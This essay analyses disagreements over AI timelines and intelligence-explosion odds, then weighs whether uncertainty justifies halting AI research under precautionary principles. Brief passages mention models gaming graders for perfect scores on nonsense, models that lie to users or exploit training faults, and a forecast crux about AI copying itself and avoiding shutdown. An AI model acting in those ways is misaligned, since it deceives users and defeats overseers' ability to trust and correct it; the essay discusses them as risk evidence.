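In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed how soon AI might overtake human experts. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, now works at Google DeepMind. Their host, Dwarkesh Patel, writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that he expected a debate but found they agreed on a lot. They differed mainly over an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that they soon surpass every human expert. Patel reports that Erdil gives this around a 20% chance before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

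### What the outcome would settle

Suppose Erdil puts the probability of an explosion before 2029 at exactly 20% and Kokotajlo puts it at exactly 50%. If one happens, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome 2.5 times the probability Erdil did (50/20), and if none happens, Erdil will have given that outcome 1.6 times the probability Kokotajlo did (80/50). An onlooker who initially thinks the two are equally likely to be the better forecaster should become 71% confident that it is Kokotajlo if there is an explosion, but only 62% confident that it is Erdil if there isn't.

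In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, critics will say everyone who thought it possible has been discredited. He compares this with the 2016 US election, when Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance and others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. Silver's final figure for Trump was about 29%, so a Clinton win would have been only weak evidence for the confident forecasters, favouring them by 1.4 to 1.

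A question with an earlier deadline could better distinguish Kokotajlo's view from Erdil's. Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. If he means 55%, and Erdil would say 5%, then automation in 2027 would favour Kokotajlo by 11 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil by 2.1 to 1. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo probably expects at least as much, so if these predictions came true, they would not distinguish the two views.

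### Different events under one name

Erdil's own words differ from the summary. He gave "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years, almost a year longer than the period before 2029. He was also talking about a narrower event, a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself on a roughly fixed stock of chips. AI that surpassed every expert with the help of many more chips would not count. If his figure is 10%, an explosion would favour Kokotajlo by 5 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1.

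Kokotajlo's dates are harder to follow because he gives them for several milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast he co-wrote, defines the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast was that this would probably happen in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The update also puts the chance of a more demanding milestone before 2028, AI that can automate all white-collar work, at 35–65%.

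Even Patel misstated Kokotajlo's view in their conversation, introducing him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he did not think so, and that his claim was about losing control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially.

The forecast for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone gives a 55% chance of automated research under that assumption, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past the deadline. Their overall probability is 0.7 × 55%, or about 39%. Someone else might state 39% outright and seem to disagree about the technology, when the two figures differ only because 39% includes the political possibility of a slowdown.

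### Starting points and models of progress

People can agree on exactly how strong new evidence is and still end up with very different probabilities. If a result is three times as likely when an explosion is coming as when it isn't, someone who starts at 25% should move to 50%, while someone who starts at 5% should move to only 14%.

In 2025, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu expected to wait until 2045 or later, and thought an intelligence explosion implausible. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, and he gives an explosion a 10–20% chance. He has moved towards Kokotajlo, but it is hard to say how far, because "implausible" could mean 1% or 10%.

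Informed people also disagree about how AI progress works. In a software-only singularity, better AI finds more efficient ways to use the same chips, which produces still better AI. Erdil described this loop as continuing through many orders of magnitude before it slows to a stop, with perhaps ten years of progress in six months. That would require improvements to keep coming quickly even as the easy ones run out.

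Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 18 months. If each takes 20% longer, ten doublings take more than eight years. The second doubling takes 3.2 months in the first case and 4.8 in the second, a difference that is hard to detect in noisy data. Two people can therefore accept all the measurements made so far and disagree completely about what will happen by 2029.

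The same problem affects forecasts based on the time horizon. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues wrote that people strongly disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially as the computation behind AI increases, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions.

### Private evidence and interests

Kokotajlo's group moved its dates mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, with access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many tests. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

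Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Under their most aggressive model, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance. But under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the same calculation gives only a 1.08-fold acceleration from AI, which would not justify an earlier date.

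An insider and an outsider can both reason well and reach different conclusions because they see different evidence. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version omits the supporting evidence. Outsiders also see fewer models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably describe one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. Anthropic's recent internal models make that account much harder to defend.

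Outsiders cannot simply adopt the insiders' view, because insiders also disagree. Erdil, who works at a leading AI company, remains more sceptical than Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now works outside the companies. Lifland and colleagues support their new date with several simple extrapolations, most of which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these rely on data from Anthropic, so they are weaker evidence than as many independent methods would be.

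Interests are another possible source of disagreement, but they often favor more than one conclusion. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. A company might gain from a claim that its technology will soon be so powerful, but it is less likely to gain from his view that laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. Patel had an interest of his own when he interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu in 2025, because he had invested in Mechanize, a fact he disclosed.

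### Whether current methods are enough

A crux is a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one side. One crux about capability, which Sarma and colleagues identify in their review for RAND, is whether scaling up current methods is enough for general AI. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI.

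That is a strong majority, but it does not settle the date. Someone who thinks current methods are insufficient can still expect a new one by 2029. Most respondents also answered before seeing what RL did for language models in 2025 and 2026.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in an October 2025 interview that general AI was about a decade away and that RL was terrible, though better than earlier methods. He objected that training strengthens every step of an attempt that reaches the right answer, including the wrong turns, and compared this to sucking supervision through a straw. A person would look back and work out which steps had helped.

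He also doubted that a second language model could solve the problem by grading each step. Models learn during training to exploit such graders' mistakes, and he described one that got a perfect score for nonsense. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects RL to spread from mathematics to work that a simple program can't check.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL and a co-author of *Reward is Enough*, thinks almost the opposite. In September 2025, he told Patel that language models imitate what people would say and have no real goal in the world, so they get no signal about whether they acted well. He expects systems that learn continually from the consequences of their actions to overtake language models.

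Karpathy and Sutton are sceptical for conflicting reasons, though people sometimes cite them together. Karpathy doubts the learning signal that RL provides, while Sutton doubts the pretrained model underneath. Someone persuaded by Sutton should consider RL on top of language models less likely to reach general AI, and the approach of David Silver's company, which is to learn from experience alone, more likely to. Someone persuaded by Karpathy has reason to doubt both.

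Dario Amodei has called Sutton's argument an interesting puzzle that probably does not matter, as Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. He thinks a model's learning from the text in front of it falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. He also sees plenty of evidence that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Even if they did not, he argues, models would still master everything that can be checked. That would be enough to transform programming, but not to match people across most cognitive work.

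Karpathy has since joined Anthropic. According to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*, he strongly supported Amodei's proposal to slow the pace of progress. His support might mean he now expects general AI sooner, but someone who expects it in ten years could support the same proposal. He may also still think as poorly of RL as he did before.

Patel has changed his view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he spent a year and a half arguing that models' weak learning abilities limit their usefulness. He still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. But The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports that he now predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

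### A debate about extrapolation

An online debate between two researchers, Tsvi and Abram, focuses on the inference from today's successes to general AI. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi understands Abram to give about a 50% chance of rapid, unlimited self-improvement by 2029. Tsvi accepts that models keep mastering new tasks, but he asks what justifies expecting them to master truly novel ones soon.

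Abram began by arguing that GPT-2 wrote like a middle-school pupil and GPT-4 like an undergraduate, so it would be odd if progress stopped near human level. Tsvi pointed out that the training text comes from people, which would explain why progress might stop there. Abram accepted that this defeats his argument as he had first stated it.

Abram's better argument is about RL. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. If it is trained on people's ratings of its answers, it can improve as long as people can recognise a better answer, and they can usually recognise better answers than they can write. With RL on tasks that a program can grade, human judgement no longer sets the limit. Abram sees these as two major changes of method within a few years and expects companies to find more.

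An audience member, Mateusz, objected that this was like whack-a-mole, because Abram could suggest a fix for each weakness Tsvi named, but there would be others nobody had thought of yet. Abram answered that AI developers can try again after each failure, and that AI only has to become good enough at research to take over the search for fixes.

The answer is good evidence that developers will eventually overcome many obstacles, but not that they will do so by 2029. If five unknown obstacles remain and developers remove them one at a time, taking a year for each, general AI arrives in late 2031. AI could shorten this by helping with the research, so the argument again depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

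Some of the evidence in the debate is also out of date. Both men agreed that models did poorly on novel problems. Abram described basic errors that models made in category theory, a branch of mathematics, but he had not tried the newer reasoning models. If this autumn's mathematical proofs hold up, and people did not supply the new ideas, they weaken Tsvi's case considerably.

### When an equally informed person disagrees

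Abram admits that his forecast depends on whom he has talked to most recently. After talking with Tsvi, his median date for superintelligence is decades away, and after talking with Kokotajlo, it is less than ten years away. Philosophers have written a lot about whether people should respond to disagreement in this way. They usually discuss epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

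In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends dividing a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that each person owes $43, and the other is just as confident that it is $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, each should become much less confident. Adam Elga defends a general version of this conclusion, now called the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argues that before hearing the answers, each friend would have thought the other just as likely to be right, and hearing them gives no independent reason to change that.

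Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the quality of the reasoning. If the evidence supports 20%, and one person judges it correctly while the other mistakenly reaches 80%, it seems wrong for both to move to 50%. In his view, the person with better reasons may move less, and in his early work he allowed them not to move at all.

On the equal weight view, Kokotajlo and Erdil should both move to about 35%. That would be sensible if they were clearly peers. But unlike the friends in the restaurant example, who have a long record of similar sums and can check the answer with a calculator in seconds, Kokotajlo and Erdil have no record on intelligence explosions and no quick way to settle the question. Their recent revisions don't show which of them is more reliable either, because both moved to earlier dates, Erdil since 2025 and Kokotajlo's group after METR's report.

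Kelly's view avoids unjustified compromise, but it is hard to apply to one's own disagreements. Kokotajlo and Erdil presumably both think they have the better reasons. For either to cite the other's forecast as proof of poor judgement would assume the answer to the question in dispute. Christensen therefore says people should assess a peer on independent grounds, such as the peer's knowledge and the accuracy of their earlier predictions. He allows an exception for absurd answers, such as a friend's claim that each share of the bill is $450 when the whole table spent less than that.

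Elga argues that people who disagree about one tangled question often disagree about many related ones, so they may never have regarded each other as peers. Patel says that Kokotajlo and Erdil also differ over how well future AI is likely to treat people. The more such differences they have, the harder it is to find a neutral basis for comparing their judgement.

The choice of peers also affects the result. If Kokotajlo averages his 50% with Erdil's 20%, he gets 35%. If he adds ten experts who each say 5%, he gets 10%. Moving halfway towards each new person doesn't work either, because the result depends on the order of the conversations, a fault that Abram's habit shares. Someone at 30% who talks first to a person at 60% and then to one at 10% ends at 27.5%. In the opposite order, they end at 40%.

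It seems better to compromise on parts of the forecast than on the total. Suppose that Kokotajlo's 50% comes from a 75% chance that AI research becomes fully automated before 2029 and a 67% chance that this leads to an explosion by the forecast's deadline, while Erdil puts those chances at 50% and 40%, which gives him 20%. Discussing the measurements might bring them both to 65% for automation. If their views on what would follow stayed the same, their totals would then be about 44% and 26%. The remaining gap would come from a question that neither can currently answer, and each would have reason to be less sure of his figure for it.

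Discussion alone may change very little. Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* describes a Forecasting Research Institute experiment in which worried experts and sceptical superforecasters discussed the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The experts spent a median of 31 hours on the project and the superforecasters 80. The experts' estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, while the superforecasters' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The participants also identified cruxes, one of which was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

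### Rules for arguing about RL

People with a view on RL should say in advance what observation would change their minds. A sceptic might say, "If RL on mathematics and code alone also raises a model's score on unpublished legal work by ten points, I will double my odds that RL reaches general AI by 2030." If a supporter says that RL will work once the environment is rich enough but doesn't define "rich enough", no result can count against the claim.

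People who disagree should also explain why they change their views. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists four reasons for predicting an earlier date for automated programming, most of them based on new measurements. It also reports that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Because the update separates the measurements, which readers can check, from his impression, which they can't, readers can accept one and doubt the other.

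People should hold welcome and unwelcome evidence to the same standard. Someone who distrusts Anthropic's figures on how much AI speeds up its staff, because the company chose what to publish, should be equally careful with OpenAI's figures on how often its agents fail at research tasks. Treating a rising score after RL as proof of progress and a flat one as the result of a faulty test would be inconsistent. One reader, who used AI every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described, asked him whether he had a real job. That reader's experience is evidence and should be judged by the same standard as that of a programmer who says AI has doubled their output.

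A personal stake in a claim is a reason to discount it, but doesn't show that it is false. Silver, for example, runs a company that depends on RL. If he would praise the method 95% of the time if it works and 80% of the time if it doesn't, his praise has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. A fair critic would give the praise that small weight and examine his arguments separately, rather than say that RL must fail because Silver profits from the belief that it will succeed. Naam strikes the right tone when he calls the influential charts of AI progress badly misleading but their makers honest and competent.

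People shouldn't change what a prediction means after seeing the result. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had happened at Anthropic and that people had read too much into the prediction. Mowshowitz, who often agrees with him, still judged the prediction clearly wrong. Sceptics can make the same mistake. Someone who said RL would never help a model find new mathematics is changing the claim if they now say a proof doesn't count because it combines known ideas. They could instead say, "I was wrong about proofs. I now think choosing worthwhile problems is the hard part, and I give RL a 20% chance of achieving that by 2030."

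## Whether missing proof justifies halting research

Nobody has proved whether RL will reach general AI by 2030. This lack of proof doesn't justify either halting the research or leaving it alone, though some people use it to argue for one or the other. There are better arguments for both. Halting here means stopping a defined kind of research for a fixed time or until some condition is met.

The simplest argument for a halt runs as follows:

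1. Nobody has shown that RL will not reach general AI soon.
2. General AI might be catastrophic.
3. If nobody can rule out that an activity will cause a catastrophe, the activity must stop.
4. So RL research must stop.

### The argument for stopping

The lack of proof that RL will fail is no reason to think it will succeed, because proof could be equally lacking whether the chance of general AI by 2030 were 1% or 90%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who put transformative AI by 2043 below 1%, could agree that nobody has shown RL will fail, and so could Kokotajlo, who expects full automation of AI research in 2027. Treating the lack of proof as evidence that RL will succeed is an argument from ignorance, the inference that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it.

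The claim that general AI might be catastrophic is better supported. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought extinction from AI much less likely, but they still treated it as more than a bare possibility.

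These figures are not about RL or 2030. Scher and colleagues see the main danger as superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They worry about general AI partly because it might automate AI research and quickly lead to superintelligence. People who doubt that this would happen quickly, such as Ege Erdil, have less reason to expect a catastrophe soon after general AI arrives.

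The argument for a halt depends mostly on the rule that an activity must stop if nobody can rule out a catastrophe, and this rule forbids far too much. Nobody can rule out that research on a mild virus will start a pandemic, or that abandoning the research will leave people defenceless against the next pandemic. Halting AI research has the same problem. Scher and colleagues allow that countries might go beyond sanctions to disrupt a project that threatens their proposed agreement, and nobody can prove that such a confrontation would never lead to war between nuclear powers. The rule therefore forbids governments to enforce the halt it requires. Limiting the rule to new activities would not help, because policing the world's AI chips would also be new.

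The rule would also make any halt permanent, since nobody could ever completely rule out a catastrophe from general AI. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions under conditions that are demanding but fall short of proof. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that their methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

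Even if the rule were sound, a halt to RL research would be an odd conclusion to draw from it. It would cover a program that learns to play Pong but not pretraining, which OpenAI's chief scientist credits with most of the company's recent progress. The MIRI proposal instead limits the total computation used to train a model, whatever the method.

### The argument for carrying on

The opposite argument, that the research may continue, has the same form. Its premises are that nobody has shown that general AI is near or would be dangerous, and that governments should restrict only what someone has shown to be dangerous.

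*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) gives several examples of arguments against regulating AI while its risks are unproven. When California debated a safety bill for advanced AI models, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that the bill dealt with nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain while there is no consensus about existential risk.

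The lack of a consensus that AI is dangerous doesn't mean experts agree it is safe. If half of experts gave catastrophe a 10% chance and the other half gave it 0.1%, there would be no consensus, but the average would still be about 5%.

Demanding proof of danger before any restriction would also rule out too many sensible precautions. Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) mentions a collection of cases, including asbestos, in which governments responded too slowly to real risks. In 1991, when the evidence that people were causing climate change was weaker than it is now, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," and argued that small island states could not wait for the evidence to become conclusive.

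McGinnis does more than appeal to ignorance. He also compares benefits with risks, but a fair comparison has to use the same forecast for both. If general AI is unlikely by 2030, so are its largest benefits, and the only near-certain benefits come from improving narrower systems. It is inconsistent to count the cures that general AI might bring by 2030 while dismissing its dangers because general AI is speculative. The advice to wait for better knowledge is also sound only if that knowledge arrives while people can still act on it.

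### When missing evidence counts against a claim

A failure to find evidence can be informative if someone has searched in the right place. Suppose a search would find evidence for a claim with probability *d* if the claim were true, and would never produce false evidence for it. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − *d*) / 1 = 1 − *d*

If someone is 50% sure that a lost ring is in a drawer, and a search that would find it there 95% of the time turns up nothing, their confidence should drop to about 5%. If they only glanced inside, and a glance would find the ring there 10% of the time, their confidence should drop only to 47%.

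By the same reasoning, the lack of a proof that RL will fail to reach general AI by 2030 is only weak evidence that it will succeed. Such a proof would be very hard to find even if RL is going to fail, because RL is a broad family of methods and whether it meets a deadline depends on future inventions and spending. If researchers had only a 1% chance of finding a proof assuming RL will fail, the absence of one should raise a 20% credence in success to about 20.2%.

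A lack of evidence that AI is dangerous can be evidence of safety, depending on the tests. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 1 of every 100 situations, and testers try 300 independent ones. They have about a 5% chance of missing the problem, so a clean result is good evidence against a fault that common. But if the fault appears once in 10,000 situations, they will miss it about 97% of the time, and it would still appear often in a model that millions of people use.

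Tests of today's models are also weaker evidence about more capable ones. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, good test results today are little evidence that later systems will be safe. But the lack of evidence for a danger that current tests can't detect doesn't support believing in it either, so that belief needs other grounds. Scher and colleagues point to failures researchers can already see, such as models that lie to users or exploit faults in their training tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. These failures are evidence that current methods are unreliable, but they don't show how much worse the problem would become.

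### Weak and strong versions of precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting against possible serious harm before scientists agree on the risk. Under one of the most influential versions, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not make uncertainty a reason to take any particular measure.

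Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, governments need not wait for proof of danger before regulating RL research. The principle could support requiring companies to report large training runs, which would cost them little. It would support a halt only if no cheaper measure could reduce the risk as much.

The United Nations wording of the precautionary principle is also about the environment. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle now extends to threats to human life in general and obliges states to regulate AI. Courts and treaties have applied it to public health, but its status remains disputed. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had yet ruled authoritatively that it was a principle of general international law.

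Stronger versions of the precautionary principle place the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so it matters a great deal here, where the evidence is mixed. Sunstein quotes two examples. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. In 1998, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin wrote that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof.

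Druzin and colleagues would place the burden of proof on AI developers, who could not put a system on the market until they fully understood its potential harms, including any threat of extinction. One reason, which Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice gave in a dissent in a nuclear tests case, is that the party creating a risk may hold most of the information about it. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support. The court held in 2010 that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends shifting the burden, partly because doing so makes clear to firms that they must research the risks they create.

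Weeramantry's point applies well to AI, because outsiders cannot see much of the evidence about leading models. But it matters what a developer would have to prove. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that this would be harmless. A company could try to meet a similar standard for one model and one danger, such as helping amateurs to make a weapon. Requiring proof that RL research will never lead to a dangerous system would amount to a permanent ban, because no company could provide it.

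A rule about sales could be too weak, because if a system escaped its developer's control during training or internal use, the harm would come before anyone had to prove anything. The Wingspread wording leaves other practical questions open. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* lists several, including who pays for a precaution and how much precaution is too much.

### Sunstein's objection and two repairs

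Sunstein rejects the strong versions of the precautionary principle because they give no guidance. Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risk forbids every option. He thinks the rule seems workable only because people consider some risks and overlook others. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they often neglect the wider effects of a regulation. Someone who imagines a rogue machine may forget the patients whom faster research would have saved, or the reverse.

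Sunstein accepts that even a low chance of disaster may justify regulation. In his later book *Laws of Fear*, as Druzin and colleagues report, he proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which regulators should allow a large margin of safety against potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Druzin and colleagues think this would justify regulating AI. They are probably right about moderate regulation, but Sunstein's original objection applies again if a measure could itself cause a catastrophe.

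The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in 2006. It is a form of maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Anyone who always followed maximin would never cross a road. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet several conditions:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees.
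- The other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

RL research may meet the condition about probabilities, because the date of general AI is deeply uncertain. The condition about gains is more doubtful, because a person with an incurable disease probably isn't content with today's technology, even if a healthy person in a rich country might be. Maximin also favours a halt only if the worst realistic outcome of halting is better than that of continuing. It gives a halt much less support if halting could realistically end in nuclear war.

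*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for concentrating on the worst case. One is that people who cannot assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. A person who confidently gives RL a 20% chance of reaching general AI by 2030 could therefore support a halt because they are averse to risk, without mentioning missing proof.

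Daniel Steel, another philosopher, adds a test of consistency. In his account, each version of the precautionary principle specifies a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. People may not use a version to recommend a precaution if it also gives grounds against that precaution. Among the precautions that pass this test, they should prefer the least costly.

One version of the precautionary principle is to restrict any activity with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. Many researchers think building superintelligence has such a route. But if enforcing a halt through military threats could also plausibly lead to war, the same principle counts against a halt enforced that way. It could still support inspections of large data centres, which carry much less risk of war. To defend the full halt, its advocates would have to show that the route from AI to catastrophe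 is better supported than the route from enforcement to war, or design a halt that avoids the threat of war.

### The case for conservative limits

Scher and colleagues make a much better case for a halt than the simple argument does, because they combine uncertainty with claims about irreversible harm and about how long precautions take. In their proposal, the United States and China would lead an agreement against training any new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and smaller runs would need no approval. The limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, used about four times the permitted computing. People could keep using existing models.

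The reasoning is that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so any limit on training could be set too low or too high. If it is too low, the world goes without some useful AI, and governments can raise the limit later. If it is too high, someone may build a system that people cannot control, and lowering the limit would then be useless. It therefore makes sense to accept a greater risk of setting the limit too low, since that mistake can be corrected.

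Scher and colleagues also argue that a halt becomes harder with time, because chips spread to more places and governments may build secret data centres. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which is more invasive.

Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit would achieve what now takes 243 (3⁵) times as much computation. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The proposal therefore also restricts some research on algorithms, though Scher and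 colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

The link between unpredictability and irreversible harm is a good reason for caution, but it does not determine how much training compute to allow. Nobody knows that 10²⁴ operations is safe, and uncertainty alone would favour a lower limit such as 10²⁰, or better still, no training at all. Scher and colleagues stop well short of that because they want to keep useful AI, so they are already weighing the losses from a limit against the risks. Some of those losses are irreversible too, since lifting a halt would not bring back people who died waiting for a treatment that faster research would have found. Such losses are much smaller than extinction, so how much they matter depends on how likely extinction is.

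The argument about lead time supports preparing for a halt more directly than it supports beginning one. Suppose governments need four years to negotiate a treaty and build an inspection system, but clear signs of danger will appear only one year before the danger itself. Governments would then have to start at least three years before those signs appear, but they could locate chips and train inspectors while AI research continued. The case for an immediate halt requires the further claim that the danger might arrive before the preparations are complete. Scher and colleagues think it might, but they accept that the political will for a halt does not yet exist. They therefore suggest stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building.

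Their case also depends on an estimate of the risk. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because societies already take strict precautions against disasters that are much smaller and less likely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could accept everything they say about unpredictable thresholds and still reject the halt.

### Whether a pause would backfire

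In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose places the burden of proof on people who want a pause. Governments do not pause most new technologies, so she thinks they should pause AI only if the benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh the costs.

Requiring proof from those who want to halt research is a sensible default for most technologies, but the people who run most industries don't expect a substantial chance of disaster. Scher and colleagues report that Dario Amodei has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. They largely accept the burden of proof, agreeing that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technology but arguing that superintelligence is an exception.

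Dividing the burden of proof seems fairer than placing all of it on one side. Developers should have to produce evidence about their own systems, since others often can't. People who propose a global halt should have to show that it is likely to do more good than the alternatives.

Besides appealing to the burden of proof, Belrose argues that a pause would make alignment research worse, because researchers learn by testing their ideas on capable models. A pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4 or weaker. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had little to test their ideas on and, in her view, produced a lot of misleading theory. In the online discussion that followed, a critic replied that MIRI's failure to solve alignment is no evidence that the problem is easy, since MIRI would also be expected to fail if the problem were very hard. Belrose's argument has also weakened with time, because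 a halt in late 2026 would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4.

Another objection is that chips would keep improving during a pause. If computation per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it will be 16 times as high after ten years and 256 times as high after 20. Belrose fears that companies would use all of this improvement as soon as the pause ended, and that capabilities would jump too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes.

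Over a ten-year pause, the factor of 16 from cheaper chips alone would cover only about 60%, on a logarithmic scale, of the hundredfold step in pretraining compute from one GPT generation to the next. But companies could also spend more money or use algorithms they had developed during the pause. The MIRI proposal reduces the problem by restricting research but doesn't eliminate it, because chip production would continue. Lifting the halt gradually would help, though Belrose doubts that governments would manage this.

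She also expects that a pause in only some countries would drive research to less careful places. Scher and colleagues agree that a halt in one country would not be enough. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

In the discussion, critics accused Belrose of attacking a plan that few people supported. They saw national limits as a temporary step towards an international agreement. She replied that calling a pause temporary does not make the agreement more likely. She is right on this point, because anyone who recommends the national step has to consider what happens if the agreement never comes.

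The critics cited the ban on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Both show that international limits can work without a world government. Neither closely matches a halt to advanced AI, which would require the leading countries to give up something they can't replace. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and the main nuclear powers kept their weapons.

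Belrose would oppose a global pause even if countries could agree on one, because she thinks enforcing it would increase the risk of permanent tyranny. In the discussion, she put the chance of such tyranny at about 30–40% if the effort succeeded, compared with a 1–2% existential risk from AI alignment failures. Scher and colleagues think the risk of tyranny is greater without an agreement, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it.

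A global pause would be far more dangerous than the risk it is meant to prevent if Belrose's figures are right, but it looks much better if the risk of extinction is 10% and inspections rarely lead to tyranny. Neither set of figures has a track record, but the disagreement is at least about the likely effects of a pause. Evidence about arms-control inspections or the behaviour of AI systems could change either side's view.

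### What a halt requires besides uncertainty

An advocate of a halt can replace the rule that any possible catastrophe requires a stop with several claims that together make a reasonable case:

1. The research has a substantial chance of producing general AI, or something more capable, within the period the halt would cover.
2. There is a credible route from such a system to a catastrophe that people could not reverse.
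3. The halt would make that catastrophe considerably less likely, even allowing for other methods and other countries.
4. The costs and dangers of the halt would be smaller than the harm it is expected to prevent, and no cheaper measure would do nearly as well.
5. Waiting for better evidence would leave too little time to act.

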